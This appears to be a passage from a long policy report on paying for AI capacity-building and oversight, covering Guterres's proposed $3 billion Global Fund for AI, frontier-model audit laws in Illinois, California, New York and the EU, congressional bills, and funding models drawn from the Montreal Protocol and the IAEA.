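UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a Global Fund for AI to help countries that have few specialists and little money. Governments, foundations and companies would contribute voluntarily, and his target is $3 billion. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly pledged money to the fund.

A target is the amount an organiser hopes to raise. A pledge is money a donor has announced, a commitment is money the donor has formally promised to a fund, and a disbursement is money paid out.

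### From a proposal to a target

The idea for a global AI fund came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. In September 2024 the body recommended the fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", so that countries in every region could at least adapt AI models to local needs and take part in international work on governance. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted the same month, governments asked Guterres to propose "innovative voluntary financing options" but did not create a fund.

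The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), submitted in July 2025 as report A/79/966, suggests an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion to help a first group of the least prepared countries over two to four years. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks the Global Digital Compact, lists the financing milestone as "Completed", but the milestone only required submitting the report, not raising money.

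Guterres then said in a speech published by the United Nations that he would soon begin consultations on setting up the fund. In February 2026, at the AI summit in New Delhi, he announced the $3 billion target (Global Issues, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*). In July he promised to present recommendations for the fund soon (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). On 23 November, 26 months after the advisory body's recommendation, the fund was still only a proposal (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue it.

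In New Delhi, Guterres pointed out that $3 billion is less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. The comparison holds for any company with revenue above $300 billion, but it shows only that such a company could afford to pay. A donor would bear the full cost of its gift but share the resulting new customers and goodwill with its competitors.

Governments also have money for AI, but they spend much of it at home, as Olson and Zeckhauser's theory would predict. The AI measures Britain announced in October 2026 total about $830 million, more than a quarter of Guterres's target.

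Politics is another obstacle. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A smaller funding target wouldn't address that objection. But the objection doesn't explain why governments that support the UN's work on AI have not pledged. Some may be waiting for the recommendations, since it is hard to budget for a fund whose rules and administrator are not settled.

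### Five tiers of national capacity

In his 2025 report, Guterres sorted countries into five tiers, because a country's AI capacity affects who will lend to it or invest in it.

| Tier | What a typical country has | Likely sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | Unreliable power and internet, few experts, usually no AI strategy | Its own budget, aid and philanthropy |
| 1: AI experimenters | Basic computing in universities or government, some pilot projects | Mostly the same |
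| 2: AI ready | Mid-sized computing centres, new start-ups, a strategy in use | A mix of philanthropy, development banks and private partners |
| 3: AI-enabled | Widespread use of AI, stable power, a skilled workforce | A similar mix, with more private investment |
| 4: AI developers | Companies that train large models | Private investors and lenders |

The fund would concentrate on moving countries from tier 0 to tier 1. Each country would get a minimum level of computing, data and skills, access to existing models it could adapt, and help with a national strategy.

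Guterres reported that 59% of UN member states, about 114 countries, had no national AI strategy in 2024. The share was 84% among the least developed countries. The UN calculated both figures from Stanford University data. In July 2026 the UN's new scientific panel found that fewer than a third of developing countries had a strategy, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference*.

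These figures probably understate the problem, since many countries that have a strategy lack a clear plan for carrying it out. But a country could regulate AI well through its existing health or banking regulators without having a strategy. For AI safety, it would be more useful to count the countries with staff who can test a model.

Claims about training have the same problem. According to Guterres's report, over 87% of graduates of a German programme for policymakers "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". An official rarely implements a national strategy alone, so several graduates may have worked on the same one. A donor who paid for results by this measure could pay for the same strategy several times.

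### How donors could pay

Guterres's boldest suggestion was that large technology platforms donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions, or one to five cents on a $100 purchase. Raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion in transactions at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower one.

His model was the airline ticket charge that helps finance Unitaid, a global health agency. It has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year. At that pace, the AI fund would take about 23 years to reach its target. Governments that adopted the ticket charge made it compulsory, whereas a platform could stop donating whenever its profits fell. Guterres proposed a similar voluntary contribution from exchanges for digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, which would have the same weakness.

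Bonds would provide money sooner. Donor governments would make legally binding promises to pay over many years, and an institution such as the World Bank would sell investors bonds backed by those promises. If donors promised $100 million a year for ten years, the fund could raise about $811 million immediately at 4% interest and use the donors' payments to repay investors. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, used this method to nearly double its funding in its first five years.

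But bonds only bring forward money that donors have already committed, and no donor seems to have committed any. They also suit vaccines better than data centres, for which Guterres suggested using them, because chips age quickly and donors could still be paying for them years after they became obsolete.

A creditor could instead cancel part of a poor country's debt if the country spent the same amount on AI. If the country was about to repay $50 million, the swap would free that money for training and equipment. If it couldn't have repaid the debt, the swap would free no cash, and the government would have to find the $50 million elsewhere or cut other services.

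Guterres favoured grants that depend on results, an approach used by the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. This gives governments a reason to finish what they start, but a tier 0 country may not have enough money to reach the first milestone without some of the grant in advance. A fund that pays governments to publish tests of the AI systems they use is more likely to produce testers than one that pays them to publish strategies.

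Companies could also give computing credits, training or discounted services. Guterres suggested that they might do so in return for access to new markets and skilled workers. This support could be useful, but it could make a ministry reluctant to criticise the company providing it, as with the credits for Britain's biosecurity laboratory.

### Large announcements and small commitments

Other organisers have announced much larger sums. The Global AI Summit on Africa resolved in early 2025 to set up a $60 billion fund, 20 times Guterres's target. In his report, Guterres warned that several recent announcements had no clearly identified source of money. He also calculated that even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, existing announcements might still leave out 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere.

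Current AI, a partnership that supports AI in the public interest, began at the Paris summit in February 2025 with $400 million in announced support and a goal of $2.5 billion over five years. Unlike the UN proposal, it had named backers from the start.

| Initiative | Target or announcement | Formal commitments | Money paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | $3 billion target | None apparent | None apparent |
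| African AI fund | $60 billion | Unclear | Unclear |
| Current AI | $400 million at launch, $2.5 billion goal | Unclear how much of the $400 million is binding | Unclear |
| Digital Cooperation Fund | No overall target comparable with the others | $8.6 million by March 2026 | The commitment figure doesn't show this |

The sums also represent different types of funding. Guterres used "financing" to cover loans, guarantees and investments as well as grants. A country must repay a loan, and an investor expects a return, so neither loans nor investments suit a testing office that has no income. A large "AI fund" could therefore spend billions without paying for any safety testing.

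### Paying for the Panel and the Dialogue

The UN created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance without a large fund. Resolution 79/325, which established them, encouraged governments, companies, foundations and others to contribute voluntarily to both and to publicly disclose what they gave.

The regular UN budget, funded by members' assessed contributions, got no new money for the Dialogue. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) concluded in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the Dialogue would have to rely on donations and on support from existing organisations. According to Global Partners Digital, four existing offices share the secretariat work: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO, the UN's digital technology office and the Secretary-General's own office. In effect, they contribute staff time in kind.

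This arrangement keeps the extra cost low but makes the Dialogue more vulnerable to the UN's cash shortage. Some member states pay their contributions late or not in full, so the UN can't always spend what its budget allows. If it leaves posts empty to save cash, the remaining staff have less time to support the Dialogue. A donor's grant for delegates' travel wouldn't make up for the lost staff time. It is unclear how much the shortage has affected the Panel and the Dialogue.

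The Panel and the Dialogue both started work despite a shortage of money, although more staff might have allowed them to do more. The Panel had more than 2,600 applicants for its 40 seats, and the General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries. In July 2026, the Panel published a preliminary report and the Dialogue met in Geneva. The Panel later produced shorter briefs, including one on building national capacity.

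The Dialogue's budget matters most to the countries that find it hardest to attend. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. If flights, a hotel and meals cost $5,000 per delegate, bringing one delegate from each of these countries would cost $555,000. That is cheap for such a large increase in participation, but delegates only discuss policy at these meetings. The same money would pay for about three of the $175,000 model tests in the earlier example.

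Voluntary funding could also affect the Panel's independence. The resolution allows companies to donate, so an AI developer could help finance scientists who assess the risks of its products. Publishing donors' names lets outsiders look for bias, but many small donors, or a few that commit for several years, would protect the Panel better.

### The Digital Cooperation Fund

The Digital Cooperation Fund, which the UN launched in 2023, collects money for the Panel and the Dialogue. It had $8.6 million in total commitments by March 2026, according to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). Its twelve listed donors are nine governments and three philanthropic organisations.

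The $8.6 million is the fund's total for all subjects since 2023, and much of it is unrelated to testing AI models. Besides AI governance, the subjects include open-source software, cooperation between cities, and digital public infrastructure, such as the systems governments use to identify people or pay benefits.

The $8.6 million that donors have given to the existing fund supports UN projects and meetings. The $3 billion fund that Guterres asked for would give countries computing, data and training, so the $8.6 million should not be counted as progress towards it.

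Every donor on the list first committed money between November 2023 and October 2024, before the Panel and the Dialogue existed. One has a second commitment date, September 2025, but no new donor appears after the resolution that encouraged voluntary contributions. This response is weak so far, though the list may not include all of it, because governments can also support the two bodies directly or lend staff.

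### Endorsing a standard without the means to apply it

The Digital Cooperation Fund also supports a set of safeguards meant to stop digital public infrastructure from excluding people or enabling surveillance. The first version, launched in 2024, had no practical tools or measurable outcomes, and the fund's staff later described it as a standard governments could "endorse but not operationalize".

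Version 2.0 added more than 250 good practices linked to measurable outcomes and a public record of each country's progress. Nine countries are now applying it and another 16 have asked for help, which the fund's summary combines into 25 countries "implementing or requesting support". The project is seeking $4 million for its work in 2026, nearly half of what the whole fund has attracted since 2023.

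A poor country can have good reasons to endorse an AI safety standard that it can't apply. Signing requires almost nothing and may bring an invitation to the next meeting or an offer of aid. The country also benefits if richer ones follow the standard. If American developers test their models properly before release, people in Barbados are safer even if Barbados does no testing of its own.

The country runs into difficulty when it has to act itself. If its health ministry promises to have an independent expert test any AI system before hospitals use it, someone has to write questions in the local language, recognise dangerous answers, keep records and advise the minister to refuse a bad system. In a tier 0 country, the few people with those skills may already work for the supplier. UNESCO's readiness assessment can identify this shortage of independent experts, but it doesn't fund their salaries.

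The ministry would probably start such tests if a donor paid for them, which is a sign that it lacks the means. Money would help much less with testing frontier models before release. Despite its large budget, Britain's institute had to wait for developers to grant it access, and a small country's institute would have less to offer them in return.

At the Bridgetown summit in Barbados in November 2026, Guterres called for talks on a shared framework for managing AI risks. His outline included common approaches to testing, independent evaluation, and support so that every country could put these into practice. That support depends on money that governments have not yet promised.

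### Computing and skills, or testing and oversight

Governments and donors disagree about which capacities to fund. One argument for funding computing and skills is that few countries have them. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75% of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries have 10%. The South Centre argues in its brief that global AI governance has pushed many developing countries' priorities aside. From this point of view, a fund that mainly paid for safety tests would help poor countries check other people's products but not build their own.

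One practical argument for paying for skills first is that a government can't hire testers if its universities don't train any. An engineer who learns to adapt a model for farmers can also learn to test one. Guterres's plan for tier 0 countries relies on this overlap, since he expects basic capacity to help officials write better laws and take part in talks on standards.

Supporters of testing reply that AI can harm people in countries that haven't built an AI industry. Companies already sell models around the world, and the UN panel found that poorer countries are disproportionately exposed to misuse because they have little capacity to limit it. Models can also be less safe in languages with little training data. Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* reports that leading speech-recognition systems had error rates below 6% in English and above 60% in Yoruba. A Nigerian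 clinic that relied on an English test of such a system could make serious mistakes.

Private investors are also more likely to pay for computing than for oversight, because they can rent out a data centre but can't earn much from a critical report. Badr Jafar, the United Arab Emirates' envoy for business and philanthropy, made a similar argument in September 2026, saying that "philanthropy's job is to fund what others will not". His examples included independent evaluation, local-language data and the people who keep a system working after a trial ends. Investors would be slow to pay for the last two as well, so his argument supports some spending on skills in addition to testing.

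The two uses need not compete much if the fund is large enough. If the UN divided $3 billion equally among the 92 countries it classes as vulnerable, over four years, each would get about $8.2 million a year. Guterres proposed starting with a smaller group, which would give each country more. Five testers at the $4,000 a week assumed earlier would cost about $1 million a year, or 13% of a country's share. At $1 billion, the bottom of Guterres's range, each country would get $2.7 million a year and the same team would take 38%. Local salaries would usually be lower, but a poor country would still have to choose more carefully between the two uses if the fund were that small.

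Basic tests are also much cheaper than a national computing centre. At two minutes per response, a native speaker could check one model's responses to all 699 prompts from the Network's second joint exercise in about 23 hours. Testers can reach a public model over the internet, so they need no local data centre, though a government that wants to test with confidential health records would have a better reason to own some computers.

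The design of a fund can determine, without open debate, whether shared evaluation gets money. Camelli and de Mooij put shared evaluation and access to computing in separate parts of their proposed roadmap for the Dialogue. They suggested paying for access through a voluntary trust fund or a system of credits, but gave evaluation no funding source of its own. If governments adopted that structure, computing and skills would have a budget, while testing would depend on whatever institutes could spare. Reserving a fixed share of any fund for testing staff, perhaps a tenth at first, would avoid this at little cost to the rest.

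A small state can also strengthen its oversight through its terms for buying AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in Bridgetown that her government should be able to cut off a company's models in an emergency, as a condition of the sale. She also agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in her country. A right to disconnect is easy to write into a contract, but Barbados would need people who can recognise an emergency and another way to keep the service running to use it well.

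## Laws that make developers pay for audits

A law can require a developer and its rivals to pay for audits, and can penalize any that skip them. As in the earlier two-developer example, the penalty has to exceed what a developer gains by skipping.

Three American states have frontier safety laws. Only Illinois requires independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026), and they don't start until 2028. The EU's rules for general-purpose models already apply, but they rely mostly on developers testing their own models.

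| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | For audits, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Auditors; no developer has to hire one | Large frontier developers | All developers of these models, with extra duties for the most powerful |
| What is checked | Whether the developer obeys the law and its own framework | Controls needed to comply with state law | No outside audit; developers publish and report | The model's risks, mainly by the developer |
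| Who selects the auditor | The developer | The developer | Nobody | The developer, or the Commission for its own tests |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer | Nobody | The developer for its own tests |
| Start | Audits from January 2028 | Criteria due by January 2028, registry by January 2029 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| After a failure | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | The auditor can lose its official status | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

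### The Illinois audit

The Illinois House passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate passed it by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. They already had outside evaluators, so the law may cost them less than it costs their rivals.

The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, a developer of such a model with revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a frontier safety framework. It must also hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has complied. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. It is unclear whether these rules would stop Accenture from auditing Anthropic, because a joint business group isn't obviously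 a financial interest in the other company.

The auditor must check whether the developer has followed the law and the developer's own framework, including risk thresholds the developer chose, but doesn't have to test any model. An honest auditor could therefore approve a company with a very weak framework. The Act does require a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff responsible for safety have real power. That covers some of the governance gaps that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks.

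Auditors can see whatever is reasonably necessary for their work, but a developer may make them read it on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report with redactions. The copy it sends to the state's attorney general is redacted too, so officials may be unable to tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing finding. However, the developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted report.

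The Act also requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day they deploy it. Deployment includes making the model available for outsiders to use, so a public preview would count. This rule would have settled much of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

The fines are big enough to make developers hire an auditor. The audit priced earlier would cost about $260,000, while a company that skipped it would risk a fine of up to $1 million, and the state would quickly notice the missing report.

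But the same fines are too small to stop a developer from breaking its own framework to launch sooner. In the earlier example, a two-week delay postponed $38 million in sales. A company that skipped its promised tests to avoid that delay could be fined at most $1 million for a first violation. A public finding that it had broken its own rules might hurt more, through lost customers or lawsuits, though the Act itself gives private citizens no right to sue.

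### California and New York

California has begun to regulate AI auditors without requiring frontier developers to use them. An earlier version of SB 53, the state's frontier safety law, included annual independent audits, but the final law did not, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The committee suggested that the main obstacle was a lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards.

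SB 813 and AB 1405, both signed on 9 September 2026, are meant to supply those rules. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. These auditors may charge the companies they assess a reasonable market rate, but the law doesn't require any company to hire one.

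AB 1405 is stricter with auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of companies' compliance with state AI law must register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors pay an annual fee and must turn down work where a financial or personal interest would impair their judgement. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove offenders from the register. Illinois will need auditors a year before this register has to exist.

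Legislators also weakened a reward for developers who volunteer for audits. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a version of the bill that would have required courts to presume that developers of certified models had taken reasonable care. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but isn't conclusive. The presumption would have given companies a strong reason to pay for certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

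The two laws could still make a later audit requirement easier to pass. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that other states were likely to follow.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups it with SB 53 and parts of the EU's AI Act as laws under which developers generally assess their own risks and disclose the results. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The fines apply to false statements and missing reports, but New York has no independent auditor to check whether what developers say about their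 safety work is true.

### The EU's larger fines

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Article 55 requires the developers of such models to evaluate them, including by deliberately attacking them, to reduce serious risks, to report serious incidents and to guard against theft. The Act has no revenue threshold, so a start-up with a powerful model has the same duties as Google. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025.

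The Act doesn't require an annual outside audit, but its code of practice comes closer. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a search finds no qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it means that the shortage weakens the duty. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, though the Act's own requirements still apply to it.

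Under Article 92, the Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for instance when a developer's documents leave doubts about compliance. The developer then has to provide access, which UK AISI can't demand.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that breaks these rules intentionally or through negligence. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the maximum is $600 million, nearly 16 times the sales postponed by the two-week delay. Even a one-in-ten chance of that fine would cost more on average than waiting. But the Commission may never impose the maximum, and a company that expects small fines will have less reason to wait.

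### Proposals in Congress

Congress could replace the state laws before the first Illinois audit. The FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would require frontier developers to publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations, as Saxena reported. Its June draft would have required large developers to hire a licensed organisation twice a year, rather than once a year as in Illinois.

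The trade-off is that a national rule would pre-empt, or override, state law. Trahan's office said that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The wider package would also stop states from regulating how developers build models. That ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it.

Developers would rather deal with one auditor than several, and a national rule would cover every American company. But if Congress cancelled the Illinois audits before federal ones started, no developer would have to be audited in the meantime. The Illinois law lets a developer comply by following a federal rule that includes independent audits and that the state has recognised as at least equivalent. Congress could therefore spare companies a second audit in Illinois without overriding the state's law.

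Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, wrote on 1 December that Trahan was reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws. Her changes would also add audits for developers whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would put the National Security Agency in charge of the review. Developers would have to give the agency access to a covered model before its first release or after a substantial modification, according to MeriTalk. The agency would have 30 days, and possibly another 30, to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological and radiological abilities. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model.

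A developer could release the model if the government failed to finish its review in time. This protects companies from waiting indefinitely, but it means that whether a model is reviewed before release depends on the reviewer's budget. Suppose the agency can review two models at once and each takes 30 days. If six developers submit models in the same week, and the agency extends every unfinished review, it completes four in 60 days. The other two could then be released without a completed review. If the agency could review only one model at a time, four could be released that way, even though the law had not changed.

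A fee for each submission would help, because the agency's income would rise with its workload. Outside evaluators could do some of the work, but Gottheimer argued that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

Both bills would go further than President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026. The order directed agencies to design a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. It expressly rules out compulsory licensing or approval, and developers that decline to take part face no penalty under it, as with the White House accord signed in September. The order may also explain why an American official said it was already policy for the United States to review models before Britain did.

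### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Under the Illinois law, a developer can't pay its auditor more for a favourable report, but it can hire a different auditor the next year. An auditor that wants to keep a client therefore has a reason to be lenient. There are four main ways to arrange who chooses the auditor and who pays for the audit.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
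|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | The developer | The developer | Quick to start, with little public spending | A critical auditor may lose the contract |
| Assignment | The regulator | The developer, at a fixed rate | The developer can't shop for a lenient auditor | The regulator has to judge who is competent |
| Levy | The regulator or an independent fund | All covered developers, by a formula | No developer can stop paying after a bad report | Developers may lobby for a low levy |
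| Public funding | The government | Taxpayers | Auditors need no money from the industry | Legislators can cut the budget |

The best evidence on assigning auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to have an outside audit, and the plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the existing system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

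Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but independent measurements found that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a limit. The plants they audited also cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall that came mostly from the worst polluters. The same auditors reported more truthfully when they worked under the new rules, so the result can't be explained by dishonest auditors being replaced.

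The experiment combined auditor assignment with central payment and repeat measurements, so its results don't isolate the effect of assignment. AI audits are also harder to check. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again the following week, but two competent auditors may disagree about whether a safety team has enough authority. With perhaps ten large developers and a handful of auditors, a company could soon get to know everyone who might audit it.

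A regulator could copy most of the Gujarat system for AI at a modest cost. Ten audits at $260,000 each would cost $2.6 million. Having a second team repeat a fifth of the work would add $520,000, and administration might bring the total to $3.4 million. A levy on the ten developers would average $340,000 each, $80,000 more than each would pay to hire its own auditor. The second team should concentrate on questions that have a right answer, such as whether the developer ran a test on the date it claimed.

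Illinois will charge large developers a share of what the state spends on running the Act, but the levy doesn't pay for the audits. Anthropic has proposed funding evaluators through either government money or a pool, so that none depends on a particular developer. A levy seems better than public funding, since Congress has been slow to raise the US testing centre's budget. It would be best for the regulator to assign the auditors too, because if developers chose them, lenient auditors would get more work, whoever paid them.

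### Objections to compulsory audits

Illinois's audit requirement won't directly burden small firms, because the $500 million revenue threshold exempts them. For a company just above the threshold, a $260,000 audit costs about 0.05% of annual revenue, whereas the eight-person firm in the earlier example spent 8.3% of its sales complying with the EU's high-risk rules. But a young company with little revenue could build a very dangerous model and avoid the audit. It would still have to publish a basic report on the model and tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 72 hours.

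Industry groups make a stronger point about the supply of auditors. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked both settled procedures and enough resources. BSA, which represents software companies, said lawmakers should determine where audits are needed before regulating the organisations that do them.

The audits would need few people, though. If each of ten developers needs five auditors for three months, the work would occupy about 13 people all year, or 50 if every company wanted its audit in the same quarter. Illinois allowed almost 18 months between signing the law and starting the audits. Few people will train as AI auditors without customers, so a state that waits for the profession to appear before requiring audits could wait a very long time. It could instead begin with narrow audits of facts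 and records and require more as auditors gain experience.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A compliance audit rewards a company for making promises that are easy to keep, and SB 315 gives developers plenty of room to make them. Minimum requirements for the thresholds and tests would leave less room. Auditors could also look for decisions that safety staff influenced, such as a delayed launch. A company with good documents and no such decisions in three years may just have been lucky, but the auditor would have reason to look more closely.

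Finally, companies might move to avoid the law. Moving offices out of Illinois would achieve little, because a large developer must still file a statement and pay the state's fee to deploy or operate a frontier model there. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' similar laws amount to a national standard in practice, since developers operate across the country. If a company with $20 billion in annual sales made 1% of them in Illinois, it would give up $200 million a year by leaving the state to avoid an audit costing about $260,000. The EU's much larger fines give companies a stronger reason to release a model late in Europe or not at all, but they would lose far more customers by doing so.

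## How other international agreements pay for compliance

A national law can make a developer pay for an audit, but no world authority can tax governments to pay for an international agreement. Governments have found other ways to pay, and four arrangements show how well some of them work. The Montreal Protocol phases out gases that damage the ozone layer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. The International Health Regulations require countries to be able to detect and report dangerous outbreaks.

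| Arrangement | Who pays | Who checks | What a country risks by failing | Shortfall it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Richer members, through the Multilateral Fund | A committee of members, mostly using countries' own data | Loss of trade in the controlled gases | Inability to pay |
| IAEA inspections | All members, by a compulsory formula | The agency's inspectors | Referral to the UN Security Council | Unwillingness to pay for a shared service |
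| FATF | Each country pays its own costs | Officials from other countries | A place on a public list that banks watch | Unwillingness to act |
| International Health Regulations | Each country, with some help from the newer Pandemic Fund | Mostly the country itself | Very little | Unclear duty and, since the Fund, inability to pay |

### The ozone fund

Governments created the Multilateral Fund in 1990 to cover the extra costs, called incremental costs, that developing countries incur to comply with the Montreal Protocol. Members refill it every three years, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

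A proposal by UNIDO, the UN's industrial development organisation, shows how the calculation works. Gacol, a Nigerian refrigerator maker, used one ozone-damaging gas to make insulating foam and another as a refrigerant. Switching to cyclopentane and HFC-134a would require an investment of $532,450. UNIDO also asked the Fund to cover six months of added running costs, which came to $2,822. UNIDO's overheads, at 13% of those two items, added $69,585 and brought the request to $604,857.

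The sum excludes Gacol's ordinary wages, steel and electricity, because the company would have paid for them under either system. UNIDO also calculated a cost of $12.37 per kilogram of gas eliminated, so the Fund can compare Gacol with other factories. An applicant may still have to find part of the money elsewhere. UNIDO's *Sudan HCFC Phase-out Investment Projects* (2010) put the cost of converting several Sudanese factories at $2.16 million, of which UNIDO planned to request only $1.69 million from the Fund.

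HFC-134a doesn't damage the ozone layer, but it is a powerful greenhouse gas, and in 2016 governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to cut the use of such gases. In *Decision 91/59*, the Multilateral Fund's executive committee approved $267,885, plus $18,752 for UNIDO, to move a production line at another refrigerator maker, Induglob, from HFC-134a to propane and isobutane. That is about $26 per kilogram, excluding UNIDO's costs. The committee also required a detailed report on the extra costs once the work was complete.

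Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, and almost all have met their first targets under the Kigali Amendment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The Multilateral Fund has approved first-stage plans for 91 countries at a total of $174.5 million, an average of less than $2 million each. From its creation to June 2026, it allocated $4.5 billion to developing countries (Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*).

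The Fund was not the only reason for the cuts. Some polluters were ready to make them anyway, as Downs and colleagues pointed out, and the treaty also has penalties. In November 2025, its members suspended trade with North Korea in one class of gases, the first time they had done this. Most of the evidence on results comes from the treaty's own bodies. MOPAN, a group of governments that assesses international organisations, last reviewed the Fund in 2020.

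A more specific criticism is that countries' self-reported data can't account for all the HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, that scientists measure in the air. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, was surprised that Argentina, India and Mexico had reported no by-product emissions of HFC-23, since studies find some even at factories with the best equipment (EIA (2025)). In November 2026 governments responded by encouraging each other to share measurements voluntarily and asking for more scientific analysis.

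They also agreed at that meeting on $695 million for 2027–2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Only $360 million of that is new money, and $335 million is carried over from earlier rounds. The two previous rounds were $540 million (IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* (2022)) and a record $965 million (KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026)). The treaty's expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*.

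Donors argued that the panel's estimates were too high. As instructed, the panel had calculated each country's cuts from an official baseline instead of from actual use. Australia and the United States also said that the previous round had given developing countries far more than they needed. The unspent $335 million supports this claim, though it may partly reflect how long it takes to approve plans and convert factories. Some small countries complained instead about fixed costs, which Cuba said weigh more heavily on countries that use little gas, much as compliance costs do on the eight-person firm in the earlier example.

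### Nuclear inspections on a frozen budget

The IAEA requires every member to contribute to its budget. VCDNP's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023) explains that the General Conference sets the scale of contributions, guided by the principles the UN uses for its own budget. The IAEA calculates the part for inspections separately. A compulsory formula addresses the problem in the earlier example, where none of the ten governments would pay for shared testing on its own.

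The money pays for about 800 inspectors, who carry out almost 3,000 checks in the field each year. IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* keeps the regular budget at €442.1 million for 2026, with no increase even for inflation, "despite increasing demand". The 2025 budget had kept up with inflation (IAEA's *The Agency’s Budget Update for 2025*). The EU (2026) warned that a series of budgets without increases means real cuts, while the agency has more and more nuclear material and facilities to inspect.

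Suppose, for illustration, that prices rise by 3% a year, the workload grows by 2% a year, and members freeze the budget for five years. The €442.1 million would then buy what €381 million buys today. Unless the agency became more efficient or took money from other work, it could afford only about 2,590 of the roughly 3,310 field checks it needed to make, so about a fifth of the inspections would be lost without any government voting to cancel them.

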